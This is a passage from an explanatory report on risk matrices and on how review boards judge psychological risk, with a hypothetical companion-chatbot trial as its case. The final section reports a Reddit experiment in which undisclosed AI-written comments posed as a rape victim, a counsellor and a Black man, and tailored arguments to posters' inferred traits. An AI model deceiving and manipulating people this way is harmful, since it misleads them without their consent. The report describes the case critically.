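Because ratings are not additive, an assessor can change the result by dividing a harm into parts, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". On the kettle's grid, a harm of severity 3 that affects one user in 2,000 each year has likelihood 4 and scores 12, which is high. If the assessor divides it into ten harms that each affect one user in 20,000 a year, each has likelihood 3 and scores 9, which is medium. The list then contains no high risk, although just as many people are hurt. Dependence is easier to divide than a scald because it can show up in many ways, such as lost sleep, missed work, neglected friends and money spent on subscriptions, and a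 conscientious assessor might list each one separately.

Another limitation in IEC 31010 is that levels of risk are difficult to combine or compare across different kinds of consequence, yet the standard also lists the ability to make such comparisons as a strength of the matrix. The Ministry of Defence states the condition more clearly, saying that different losses can share a matrix if they can be expressed in a common unit, such as money. A company can put a price on a damaged building and a day of lost production, but there is no accepted price for a month of anxiety or for a user losing the habit of making up their own mind. If both are rated "moderate", they look equal because of how someone defined the levels.

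These limits matter more for diffuse psychological harm, where the rating may be the only figure available, than for physical hazards. An engineer who doubts a kettle's hazard rating can check it against the number of scalds.

### How people draw and read matrices

The oil and gas industry has used risk matrices heavily, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed how its engineers draw them. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their work. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They removed older papers, repeated examples and papers that did not both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, which left 30.

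Five of the 30 used descending scores, in which 1 is the worst, and the others used ascending ones. As with the two chatbot hazards, that choice alone can reverse a ranking. Most of the papers the reviewers examined also coloured their grids inconsistently, so that some red cells, which mean action is required, represented less risk than some yellow ones. When the reviewers moved the boundaries between categories, the order of priorities often changed. In their example of range compression, a matrix whose top category starts at a loss of $20 million would put that loss in the same category as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

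The review covers papers that promote matrices, so it may not represent everyday practice. The reviewers also looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none. This is surprising for a tool that several major standards recommend, though it does not prove that matrices make decisions worse.

Matrices might still help people understand risks that someone else has assessed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The matrices were modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category is five times the one below. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered questions about them. Some questions only required reading a value off the grid, while eighteen harder ones required comparisons,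 such as judging which of two flood defence schemes had reduced the likelihood of a flood by more.

In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got an average of 7.60 of the 18 comparisons right, and people who read a short paragraph of text got 7.21. The difference was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant advantage over text.

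The second experiment varied the axis labels. The average score rose from 7.61 with the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 10.39 with 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer just by reading the new numbers. Apparently many readers assume that a level labelled 4 is twice a level labelled 2, even after being told otherwise.

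These participants were mostly new to matrices and had only one or two risks to consider, so professionals with a full grid might do better. The experiments also measured understanding, not the quality of real decisions. If the better labels were used for psychological harm, readers who saw 25 and 125 on the severity axis would take one harm to be five times as bad as another. That is useful if it is true, but if nobody has measured the difference, the labels only make a made-up ratio easier to understand. Sutherland and colleagues recognise that such numbers can make a rough assessment look precise, though they think vague wording is the greater danger.

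### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of the matrix accept much of this criticism. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, concedes that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He argues that matrices are meant to support decisions and that most of their faults appear when people use them in isolation. In a later article, he also rejects multiplying likelihood by consequence, and observes that little research has examined benefits such as helping people to discuss risks.

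Defenders of risk matrices most often argue that filling one in prompts useful discussion. The team has to list what could go wrong and say openly how bad each outcome would be. If an engineer rates a harm as minor and a psychologist rates it as major, they have found a disagreement they might otherwise have missed, and it hardly matters whether the final score is 8 or 12. Vatanpour and colleagues agree that a matrix can start a valuable conversation of this kind if people treat the results sceptically. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices as a coarse first sift to pick out the most significant issues for more detailed analysis, and as a way to avoid swamping senior managers with minor ones.

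Pickering and Cowley note that anyone who has numbers for both likelihood and consequence can calculate the risk directly and does not need a matrix. People use a matrix when they lack those numbers, so a critic who tells them to use proper quantities is asking for something they do not have. A team working on an AI companion today is in roughly this position.

When Bratvold presented the oil industry findings in 2013, some practitioners in the audience replied that matrices were good communication tools. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he answered that with matrices "we are having the wrong conversation". His criticism is reasonable for psychological harms, because a team that spends an hour debating whether dependence is a 3 or a 4 may never ask how many users have tried and failed to cut down, which it could find out. A matrix also prompts discussion only of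 the harms someone has put on it.

The defence seems sound if a team uses the matrix only as a meeting agenda, but it does not apply when the ratings determine what happens next. In the Australian matrix, for example, they determine whether the full assessment takes place.

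## How do institutional review boards judge psychological risk?

Universities have judged the psychological risks of research for decades without multiplying severity and likelihood scores. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve much of the research involving human participants. If a psychologist wants to ask people about a trauma, or to mislead them about their test results, the board must judge the likely distress before the study starts. It does this by comparing the study's risks with those people already face. A team with no figures for the risks of its AI companion might hope to make the same kind of comparison.

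### What a board decides

*Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017) sets out the federal rules. A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The rules cover research that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates, so a company that simply releases a companion app to the public would not normally need a board's approval.

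Boards review a study more closely if it poses more than *minimal risk*. A study is minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life, or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. One experienced reviewer can approve a minimal-risk study alone if its type is on a government list. The full board meets to review riskier studies. A study's potential benefits affect whether a board approves it, but not whether it counts as minimal risk.

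The regulatory definition of minimal risk includes both severity and likelihood, like a risk matrix. But a board only has to decide whether a study is above or below a single threshold, not score it, so it avoids arithmetic on ordinal labels. The board still has to weigh a rare, grave harm against a common, mild one, and the definition gives no rule for doing so. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Risks* (2026) compares a 1 in 10,000 chance of blindness with the same chance of severe stomach pain, and minor anxiety in 1 participant in 10,000 with minor anxiety in 1 in 5. According to the guidance, mixed cases like these can fall on either side of the threshold. The College of St. Scholastica's *IRB Determination of Minimal Risk* (2021) calls the regulatory definition "problematic and imperfect".

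### Whose daily life?

Daily life is much more dangerous for some people than for others. The National Research Council's *Determining Minimal Risk in Social and Behavioral Research* (2014) traces the dispute over whose daily life should define minimal risk to the origins of the rule. In 1979 a national commission recommended using the daily life of the general population as the standard. In 1981 the government's preamble to the final rule referred instead to the daily lives of "the subjects of the research". The rule itself specified neither group, and boards have read it both ways.

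If review boards judge risk against the participants' own lives, an interview that leaves people frightened for a week could count as minimal risk in a neighbourhood where shootings are common, because people there are frightened most weeks anyway. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, called this unjust, since it lets researchers expose people to more risk merely because their lives are already hard. It preferred the standard of healthy people, which the rules on research with prisoners already used, but added that they should be living in safe environments, since healthy people can also live amid violence. For children, it wanted the comparison adjusted for age.

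The council also proposed a new definition that explicitly mentioned the general population. The government revised the rule in 2017 without adopting that wording, and the old definition was still in force on 4 June 2026. On 1 October 2026, minimal risk was also the threshold in eCFR's *Research not involving greater than minimal risk*, the section on studies with children. Some boards have voluntarily adopted the council's standard. Florida State University's *Risk Levels, Risk Types, Examples & FSU IRB Review Pathway Matrix* (2022), for example, cites the National Academies and measures risk against the average healthy person in a safe environment.

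A fixed yardstick does not tell a board how much a study will hurt the people who take part. SACHRP's *Understanding Minimal Risk* contains seven cases from 2008 in which this federal advisory committee on human research kept the two matters apart. The threshold is always the daily life of the average person, but the estimate of harm depends on the participants. Four of the studies show how this works:

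| Study | Participants | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour interview about end-of-life decisions | Newly diagnosed cancer patients, or recently bereaved relatives | Probably above minimal risk | More distress than the average person meets |
| The same interview | Members of a support group for the terminally ill | Minimal risk | They have already spent a long time on the subject |
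| Three-hour psychiatric interview, with breaks | Stable outpatients with schizophrenia | Minimal risk | They are used to such interviews |
| Three bone marrow biopsies in five days | Leukaemia patients who have had several before | Above minimal risk | Experience does not reduce pain, bleeding or infection |
| Focus groups about relief aid | Villagers living with civil unrest after a tsunami | Above minimal risk | The dangers they already face do not raise the threshold |

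SACHRP's documents are advisory and do not represent government policy (SACHRP, 2022). The reasoning is still useful, particularly the contrast between the psychiatric interview and the biopsies. Familiarity can make a psychological procedure less distressing, but it does not reduce the damage done by a needle. The committee also thought that an experienced clinician would cause less distress in the end-of-life interview than an unskilled assistant would, so the risk of asking the same questions can depend on who asks them.

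Extending the argument about familiarity to dependence would be risky. Someone who already talks to a companion chatbot for hours a day may find another month of it entirely comfortable, yet be the participant most likely to have trouble stopping.

### Tables of harm

Boards that want more than a definition have drawn up tables. At Grand Valley State University in Michigan, the table has four levels of risk and four kinds of harm: physical, psychological, financial, and a group covering privacy, social and legal harms. The board's chair, the philosopher Paul Reitemeier, explained it in *IRB uses matrix to clarify research risks* (2014). Lehigh University uses a nearly identical table, and Coll (2016), in *Assessing Risk Level Using Magnitude of Harm*, gives the wording of each cell. The psychological column comes to this:

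| Level | Psychological harm in Lehigh's table |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | No greater than in daily life or routine tests |
| Minor increase over minimal risk | Worse than minimal, but less severe than moderate |
| Moderate risk | Upsetting but not impairing, and gone within a few days, such as sadness, nervousness or disturbed sleep |
| High and life-threatening risk | Pronounced distress during the study, or effects that impair someone or last more than a few days, such as depressive symptoms or a major change in relationships |

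These levels are easier to apply than the Australian government's "noticeable" and "significant" harm, because a rater can check whether someone's low mood lasted a week and whether they missed work. They also give a different result for the invented man who stopped answering his friends after six months with a companion chatbot. He feels happy, but the change in his relationships is large and has lasted far longer than a few days, which puts him at the highest level of risk.

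But that level is broad enough to include both two weeks of low mood and a suicidal depression, so the table has a version of the range compression that Cox found in risk matrices. This makes little difference to the procedure, since Florida State's version sends everything above minimal risk to the full board.

Grand Valley State's table also leaves out likelihood because, Reitemeier explained, researchers often do not know how frequent a harm is until the study is under way. The matrix is therefore a severity scale, despite its name, and he presented it partly as a tool for describing possible harms to participants. Such a table helps only with harms that someone has thought to list, and Reitemeier gave an example of how badly researchers can misjudge what participants will find harmful. From 1990, scientists collected blood from the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, to study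 diabetes. Other researchers later used the samples to trace the tribe's origins and concluded that its ancestors had crossed the Bering Strait. This upset people whose tradition placed their origin in the Grand Canyon.

Northeastern University's *Assessing Research Risks* (2024) defines the magnitude of a harm as the "summative measure" of its severity, duration and reversibility. It assigns no numbers to the three, so they can't be added up. The definition is more useful as a reminder that a mild harm can matter if it lasts, which is especially relevant to dependence. A board that looked only at intensity would give the same severity rating to a participant who felt slightly too attached to a chatbot for one evening and one who felt that way for two years.

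Northeastern's examples also suggest that a likely but mild harm, such as distress at answering sensitive questions, may count as minimal risk, while an unlikely but severe one, such as the accidental disclosure that a participant has HIV, may exceed it. The National Research Council thought boards went too far in guarding against unlikely but severe harms. It warned against judging the risk to everyone by the risk to an "eggshell participant", the most fragile person a board can imagine. Grand Valley State University's *Assessing Risks to Research Participants* (2024) takes a middle position, under which the most vulnerable *known* members of the group determine the risk of the whole study. If the group might include vulnerable people the researchers don't know about, such as people with a history of major depression, the board can require screening.

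### The Systematic Evaluation of Research Risks

These tables still leave likelihood to the reviewers' intuition, and board chairs have disagreed about something as routine as an allergy skin test. In 2010 Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, proposed a more methodical procedure, the Systematic Evaluation of Research Risks. It has four steps:

1. Identify the harms that the study could cause.
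2. Place each harm on a scale with seven levels of magnitude.
3. Estimate the likelihood of each harm.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of equally serious harms from an accepted activity, known as the comparator.

If the study's harms are no more likely than the comparator's at every level, the study's risks do not exceed those of the comparator.

Rid and colleagues began with five levels and arrived at seven after focus groups, academic meetings and consultations that included 43 international experts. Seven factors proved especially relevant to how bad a harm is:

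- what it feels like
- the burden of treating or reducing it
- its effect on daily activities
- its effect on the person's life goals
- how long it lasts
- how far the person can adapt
- how burdensome it is to adapt

The scale places psychological and physical harms side by side:

| Level | Physical example | Psychological example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise | None given |
| Small | Common cold | None given |
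| Moderate | Simple bone fracture | Moderate insomnia for a month |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament with lasting instability | None given |
| Major | Loss of a finger | Psychotic episode |
| Severe | Paraplegia | Major depression over decades |
| Catastrophic | Death | Severe dementia |

In the insomnia entry, the experience is merely annoying, but it comes and goes for weeks, can require medication, and stops someone from pursuing goals such as meeting friends or working. A psychotic episode may also end within a month, but it is terrifying, damages relationships, and makes ordinary daily activities impossible. The examples assume healthy, average adults, so the same harm might belong on a different level for someone who was already ill.

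Rid and colleagues gave no examples of social or economic harms because these depend too strongly on context. Losing touch with three friends, for instance, affects a person with thirty friends differently from a person with only three. The omission is reasonable, but it leaves assessors without guidance on social harm, one of the main worries about AI companions.

Rid and colleagues tested the method using sport and driving as comparators, since people accept their risks even for charity, when they gain nothing themselves. An allergy skin test passed, with a mild reaction throughout the body, a small harm, in 11 to 30 people per 100,000, compared with their figure of about 22,000 per 100,000 for a common cold. Moderate and severe reactions occurred in 2 to 5 people per 100,000, compared with about 70 bone fractures or dislocations in a surfing contest and 8 torn knee ligaments in sports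 practice. A liver biopsy failed, with bleeding that required a transfusion, a moderate harm, in 160 to 733 patients per 100,000 and 0 to 40 deaths per 100,000, compared with 0.2 deaths on one of the riskier car trips.

This procedure avoids the main fault of the risk matrix, because a board compares colds only with harms as bad as colds and never has to decide how many colds equal a fracture. Someone still has to decide that a month of insomnia and a broken bone belong on the same level. The board also compares harms one at a time, so a study with twenty small harms, each rarer than a cold, could pass even if most participants suffered at least one of them. Rid and colleagues noted that the skin test's harms were no more numerous than those of daily life, but they gave no rule for adding up harms.

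### A month with a companion chatbot

In a hypothetical trial, 300 lonely adults talk to a companion chatbot for half an hour every evening for 28 days. The first two steps are feasible. Rid and colleagues supply the severity levels for insomnia, psychosis, long-term depression and death, and they rated anxiety before a liver biopsy as small. The other placements below are guesses by analogy. The comparator figures come from Rid and colleagues' examples of driving, sport and everyday life.

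| Possible harm in the trial | Level | Comparator, per 100,000 people | Evidence on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurtful reply that spoils an hour | Negligible | 100,000 (bruise) | The trial can ask every day |
| Anxiety | Small | 22,000 (common cold) | The trial can ask every day |
| Insomnia for most of the month | Moderate | 70 (fracture or dislocation) | The trial can measure it against a control group |
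| Losing touch with friends | Unclear | None | Needs a follow-up after the trial |
| Psychotic episode | Major | 0.008 (loss of a finger) | Reports of delusions, but no rate |
| Depression lasting decades | Severe | 0.03 (paraplegia) | A month is too short |
| Suicide | Catastrophic | 0.2 (death) | Reported cases, but no rate |

The third step quickly becomes difficult. Stanford University researchers mention multiple reports of people who died by suicide after extensive conversations with chatbots, and several reports of people drawn into delusional thinking. These reports justify putting the harms on the list, but to estimate likelihoods, a board would need to know how many people had similar conversations and how many of those who came to harm would have done so anyway.

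Studies of loneliness do not fill the gap either. In Research Money's *AI chatbots being used as friends, confidants and therapists are causing harm*, the researcher Fang describes a study in which people who talked to a chatbot for longer each day tended to end up lonelier and to socialise less than at the start. This is a relationship between averages, but the method requires the proportion of people who suffer a harm of a given magnitude. To find that proportion, someone would have to decide how much extra loneliness counts as moderate and then count the participants who exceeded that amount.

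The trial cannot measure the rates of the rarest harms. When a study of *n* people finds no cases of a harm, the result usually shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If none of the 300 participants has a psychotic episode, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. Showing that it was below the comparator's 0.008 per 100,000 would take a trial of about 37 million people with no cases. Even that calculation is too optimistic, because some people would have psychotic episodes during such a trial whether or not they used a chatbot.

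Several of Rid and colleagues' comparators are risks from a single occasion, such as one car trip or one workday, but the trial lasts 28 days. Someone who takes one of the riskier car trips on each of those days has a risk of death of about 5.6 per 100,000, compared with 0.2 per 100,000 for a single trip. The method does not specify which period to use, so a board could change the result 28-fold through this choice.

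Comparing a chatbot's risk of psychosis with service workers' risk of losing a finger is legitimate if the two harms are equally bad, but it is also strange. A board would probably find it more convincing to compare a companion chatbot with online dating or starting a new friendship. Rid and colleagues chose driving and sport partly because those activities, along with work, had the most systematic data. The National Research Council called for research into the probability and magnitude of harm in daily life. Relias Media's *How do IRBs or PIs Rate the Risk of Ordinary Life Experiences?* describes one attempt, a rating scale developed by the researcher Evan Harrington that covers experiences such as social embarrassment, nuisances and loss. Ratings of how distressing these experiences are would help a board judge magnitude, but it would still need to know how often they lead to lasting harm.

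Rid and colleagues require a comparator to be acceptable as well as common. Because the acceptability of chatbots is in dispute, a researcher could not cite their everyday use to argue that a chatbot trial adds no risk beyond daily life. Such use may already be common, since 24% of the Stanford researchers' representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health purposes. But if being common were enough, any harm would become acceptable once enough people were exposed to it.

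When data are too scarce to complete the table, Rid and colleagues suggest erring on the side of caution, whereas the National Research Council warns against treating a conceivable harm as a likely one. Caution seems better for this trial because the participants are lonely, the exposure is repeated, and classifying the study as above minimal risk does not forbid it. The full board could approve it on condition that the researchers screen out people at high risk, check on participants weekly and follow them up afterwards.

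### Guidance on studies with chatbots

Some new university guidance on AI in research deals mainly with data. UCCS's *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, requires researchers to tell participants when an AI tool will interact with them. The only specific danger it lists is a data breach, and it does not mention distress or dependence. Frostburg State University's *Generative AI Use Policy* covers studies in which participants interact with generative AI, but the added risks it lists are unapproved data sharing, identification of participants and reuse of their information.

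NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI) in Human Subjects*, updated in May 2025, goes further by naming both manipulation and "dependence on technology". Researchers whose AI might manipulate participants, for example through overly persuasive messages, must avoid the system, intervene where possible or change the study. Depending on the board's risk assessment, they may also have to directly monitor the AI's interactions with participants. Consent forms must be open about what is still unknown. The university does not explain how much dependence would be too much.

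The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* describes questions about AI that the university added to its application form in May 2026. It asks researchers to consider telling participants about "psychological, social, or other potential impacts" and warns that the risks may change during a study.

The most detailed advice on chatbots is in UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which cites federal guidance from January 2026. It lists distress and inappropriate reliance among the risks a board can consider, whether or not the product is legally a medical device. Researchers should set rules for stopping the study and explain what happens if a participant discloses suicidal intent to the AI. In one example, a wellness chatbot gives healthy students tips on stress and sleep, and UMass Lowell still wants the board to examine harmful output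 and disclosures of a crisis. It also recommends keeping the same model version throughout the study, or pausing enrolment if the model changes materially, because an update could alter the risks.

Boards already encounter crisis disclosures in ordinary surveys. The University of Arizona's *Research Involving Mental Health Topics* (2026) notes that participants may unexpectedly reveal thoughts of self-harm, and the University of Washington's *Participants At Risk of Suicide* ties the need for a safety plan to how likely such disclosures are. A companion chatbot invites people to confide in it, so a researcher could hardly argue that disclosure was unlikely. The participant may also be alone with the chatbot at the time, with no interviewer present.

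Some studies about chatbots need less scrutiny. In December 2025, a US board classified a survey about chatbot use among people with obsessive-compulsive disorder as minimal risk and exempted it from further review, according to the approval letter published by OCD Action (2025). The survey did not give participants a chatbot to use. Federal rules also exempt certain "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. A ten-minute chat about holiday plans might qualify, but 28 evenings with a companion chatbot probably would not count as brief.

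Reviewers also have specialised tools, but these do not necessarily cover psychological harm. etotamiko-lab's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool v2.0* draws on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and focuses on AI-specific risks such as misclassification and unexplainable outputs. It leaves psychological harm to the board's standard process. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) argue that traditional boards struggle to keep pace with AI, and propose matching the review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. At the federal level, SACHRP approved its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release.

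Under the federal rules, which better guidance from universities would not change, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. It can consider whether the 300 participants will become dependent on the chatbot, including after the trial ends. But if a company learns from the trial how to keep millions of other people talking for longer, any resulting harm to them is outside the board's remit.

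## How well do the boards' judgements match what participants experience?

Institutional review boards in the United States share a legal definition of minimal risk, but their chairs disagree about which procedures meet it. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues, 2004) reports a 2002 telephone survey that asked 188 chairs to rate the risk of procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. If a board places a study of children in the highest category, more than a minor increase over minimal risk, it cannot approve the study unless the children might benefit directly.

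| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

The survey of sexual activity was the only psychological procedure on the list. Nearly three-quarters of the chairs thought a board could approve it and about a fifth thought it could not, so the same questionnaire might pass at one university and fail at another. Shah and colleagues suggest that the chairs may have split over the skin test because they were unsure how anxious it makes children. The shared definition did not produce agreement, although 62% of the chairs said they relied on it a great deal.

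The chairs answered alone, by telephone, and rated procedures described in a few words. A full board with a detailed protocol might be more consistent. But these ratings contradict each other, so some must be wrong, and the survey cannot show which.

Boards worry particularly about questions on trauma. Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo surveyed 123 trauma researchers for *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?* About 60% had dealt with a board that raised concerns about asking participants about past trauma, and 14% had submitted a protocol that a board refused for this reason. The most common fear was that the questions would "re-traumatize" or otherwise harm people. Researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high. Researchers can check the fear more easily, by measuring how participants feel.

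### What participants report

Two psychologists at the University of New Mexico measured how participants react to sensitive questions after their own board repeatedly objected to their questionnaires. They describe the study in the Association for Psychological Science's *'Sensitive'-Topics Research*. More than 500 students either answered questions on subjects such as rape, childhood sexual abuse and masturbation, or took IQ-type tests, which count as routine under the federal definition. The students who answered the sensitive questions reported slightly more negative emotion than those who took the tests, but found the session less mentally exhausting and more beneficial. Fewer than 4% of participants reported negative emotions above the midpoint of the scale.

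The students also compared the study with 15 ordinary stressors, such as failing an exam or having a cavity filled. On average, both groups rated each stressor as more distressing than taking part. Most of those who answered the sensitive questions thought losing $20 would be worse. These comparisons are unusually direct evidence because the legal threshold refers to daily life. However, the students were comparing a session they had just finished with events they had to remember or imagine, and people may misjudge how bad losing $20 would feel.

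Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. In their first experiment, 337 adults in Australia and New Zealand completed questionnaires about depression and anxiety and neutral questions about personality, in random order, and rated their distress from 0 to 10 after each set. The average rating was 2.16 after the mental health questions and 2.02 after the neutral ones.

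Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. Here it was 0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Paing and colleagues had decided beforehand that anything under 0.2 was too small to matter, so they could conclude that the questions caused some distress, but very little.

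Their second experiment randomly assigned 871 people to answer questions about either trauma symptoms or personality. Stress on a 100-point scale averaged 38.1 in the trauma group and 37.3 in the personality group (*d* = 0.03). But the trauma group agreed much more strongly that the research had made them think about things they didn't want to think about (*d* = 0.70). A board would have been right to expect unwelcome thoughts but wrong to expect them to make people much more distressed.

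Larger reviews have found similar results. Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined 70 samples of participants in trauma research, totalling 73,959 people. Participants felt some immediate distress, but it was not extreme, and they generally did not regret taking part. Distress was greater among people with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), especially in interviews. Some of the surveyed trauma researchers said their boards insisted on interviews for the most sensitive questions, which may increase distress for these participants.

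The most serious fear is that asking people about suicide might lead them to consider it. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies and found slightly less suicidal thinking after exposure to suicide-related content (*g* = −0.13, on a scale much like Cohen's *d*). The odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower among people exposed to that content. The evidence of a benefit is weaker than the evidence against harm. According to the National Elf Service's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, the fall in suicidal thinking appeared in studies that compared the same people before and after, but studies with a separate comparison group, which had about twice as many participants, found no effect on suicidal thinking. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and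 Schumann, 2018) also found no significant harm across 13 articles.

### The eggshell participant

Boards expect more distress than these studies found, in part because they imagine the fragile "eggshell participant" that the National Research Council warned about. A board member pictures someone breaking down after a question about abuse, and the image is so vivid that the board doesn't ask how often this happens.

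The chairs' answers about the drug study look like an example. Shah and colleagues point out that a child's car trip across town in rush hour carries about the same risk of death as the study, 1 in 100,000, yet 59% of the chairs placed the study in the highest category. The chairs had been told the likelihood. Some may have believed that nobody should expose a healthy child to any added risk of death for research, which would be a moral judgement and not a miscalculation.

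The National Research Council argues that psychological harms are especially easy to overestimate because they are diffuse. Boards have data on the pain, bleeding and dizziness that a blood draw can cause, but seldom on the pride, boredom, anger or anxiety that a questionnaire can cause.

Boards may also mistake hardship in participants' lives for vulnerability to harm from a study. The council's example is a programme that teaches people who inject drugs about HIV testing. These people face grave dangers, but the lessons and interviews do not create those dangers. When boards overestimate risk, the changes they demand to prevent an unlikely harm can ruin a study's scientific value or prevent research that would have helped the people they meant to protect.

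### The people behind the averages

A small average effect does not rule out serious distress in a few people. If a questionnaire raises distress by five points out of ten for 10 people in 1,000 and leaves everyone else unchanged, the average rises by only 0.05 points, less than half the increase that Paing and colleagues judged negligible. To protect those 10 people, a board needs to know the spread of reactions as well as the average.

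Murdoch, Kehle-Forbes and Partin (2017), in *Changes in affect after completing a mailed survey about trauma*, measured how many people's mood changed and by how much. They studied three groups of US veterans, 1,751 people in total, who had applied for PTSD disability benefits. Between 29% and 42% of each group were sadder after the survey than before it, and 13% to 23% were happier. The average change was less than one point on a nine-point scale, with *d* for sadness between 0.07 and 0.30. Women who had experienced sexual assault in the military had the largest average increase in sadness, 0.7 points. It would be accurate to report either that up to 42% of veterans became sadder or that the survey barely affected them.

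These veterans had no comparison group, and a questionnaire of 20 pages or more might lower anyone's mood, whatever its subject. To address this, Ferrier-Auerbach and colleagues randomly assigned PTSD outpatients to answer questions about trauma or about something else (*Does trauma survey research cause more distress than other types of survey research?*, 2009). The trauma group ended up sadder and more tense, though Paing and colleagues put the difference in upset at less than one point out of nine.

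A comparison group can also show how many people find any survey upsetting. In *Collecting mortality data via mobile phone surveys*, a randomised trial in Malawi, 40 of 1,174 people (3.4%) said that questions about deaths had upset them, compared with 11 of 378 (2.9%) for questions about economic matters. Twelve of the people asked about deaths were very upset, and this was more common among those who had recently lost a relative.

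Johnson, Feeny and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating and addressing emotional risks in survey research*, collect figures for groups that a board might worry about more:

| Participants | Upset by the questions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorkers surveyed in the year after the 2001 attack | 13% | 1% were upset after finishing |
| New Yorkers surveyed a year after the attack | 15% | Under 2% were upset after finishing |
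| Members of the second group who had sought mental health treatment | 28% found it stressful | 3% were still upset at the end |
| 233 psychiatric inpatients interviewed about trauma | 28% very upset | 7% stopped because they were upset |

So eggshell participants, who are unusually easy to harm, do exist, and they are not rare in a psychiatric ward. Johnson and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Labott and others, in which people discussed an upsetting experience of their choice by telephone. Participants took a median of 30 minutes to get over the distress, but individual times ranged from zero to 72 hours. A board that knew only the median would have no reason to arrange help for the next day.

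Labott's team prepared for such cases with a procedure that protected people at risk without keeping everyone else out of the study. If someone's remarks suggested suicidal thoughts, the interviewer stopped the survey and asked a fixed set of questions about the danger. Someone actively considering suicide would get an emergency call and immediate contact from a psychologist, while others could choose a later call or a list of local services.

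Safeguards like these make the reassuring results harder to interpret, because part of the evidence that boards worry too much comes from studies that already had protections in place. All the studies that Blades and colleagues pooled had ethics approval, and the National Elf Service cautions that research without the usual protections might turn out differently. Murdoch and colleagues warned veterans about upsetting questions, encouraged them to skip any they disliked and printed helpline numbers throughout.

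People who expect to be upset may also decline to take part, and those who give up halfway never reach the final mood question. McMurtrie (2023), in *On the Iatrogenic Effect of Sensitive-Topics Survey Research*, found further weaknesses across 37 studies. Only ten were randomised, none reported calculating in advance how many participants it needed, and many used unvalidated questions about distress. In one Australian survey of 3,620 adults, 2.5% became more distressed and 5% became less distressed. McMurtrie thinks such surveys pose little threat, but wants better ways to identify the vulnerable minority.

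### Two experiments on people who did not know

All these participants knew they were in a study. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. It showed some users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words and others fewer posts containing negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts (*d* = 0.02).

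The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014 and caused an outcry. Critics alleged that Facebook had manipulated people's emotions without their consent and could not know how many of them were depressed or under 18. Cornell University, which employed one of the researchers, had decided that its board did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers worked only with the results. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and the lack of any chance to opt out.

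The second experiment took place on Reddit's "Change My View" forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without disclosing their origin, which broke the forum's rules. In some comments the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts to tailor the argument to them.

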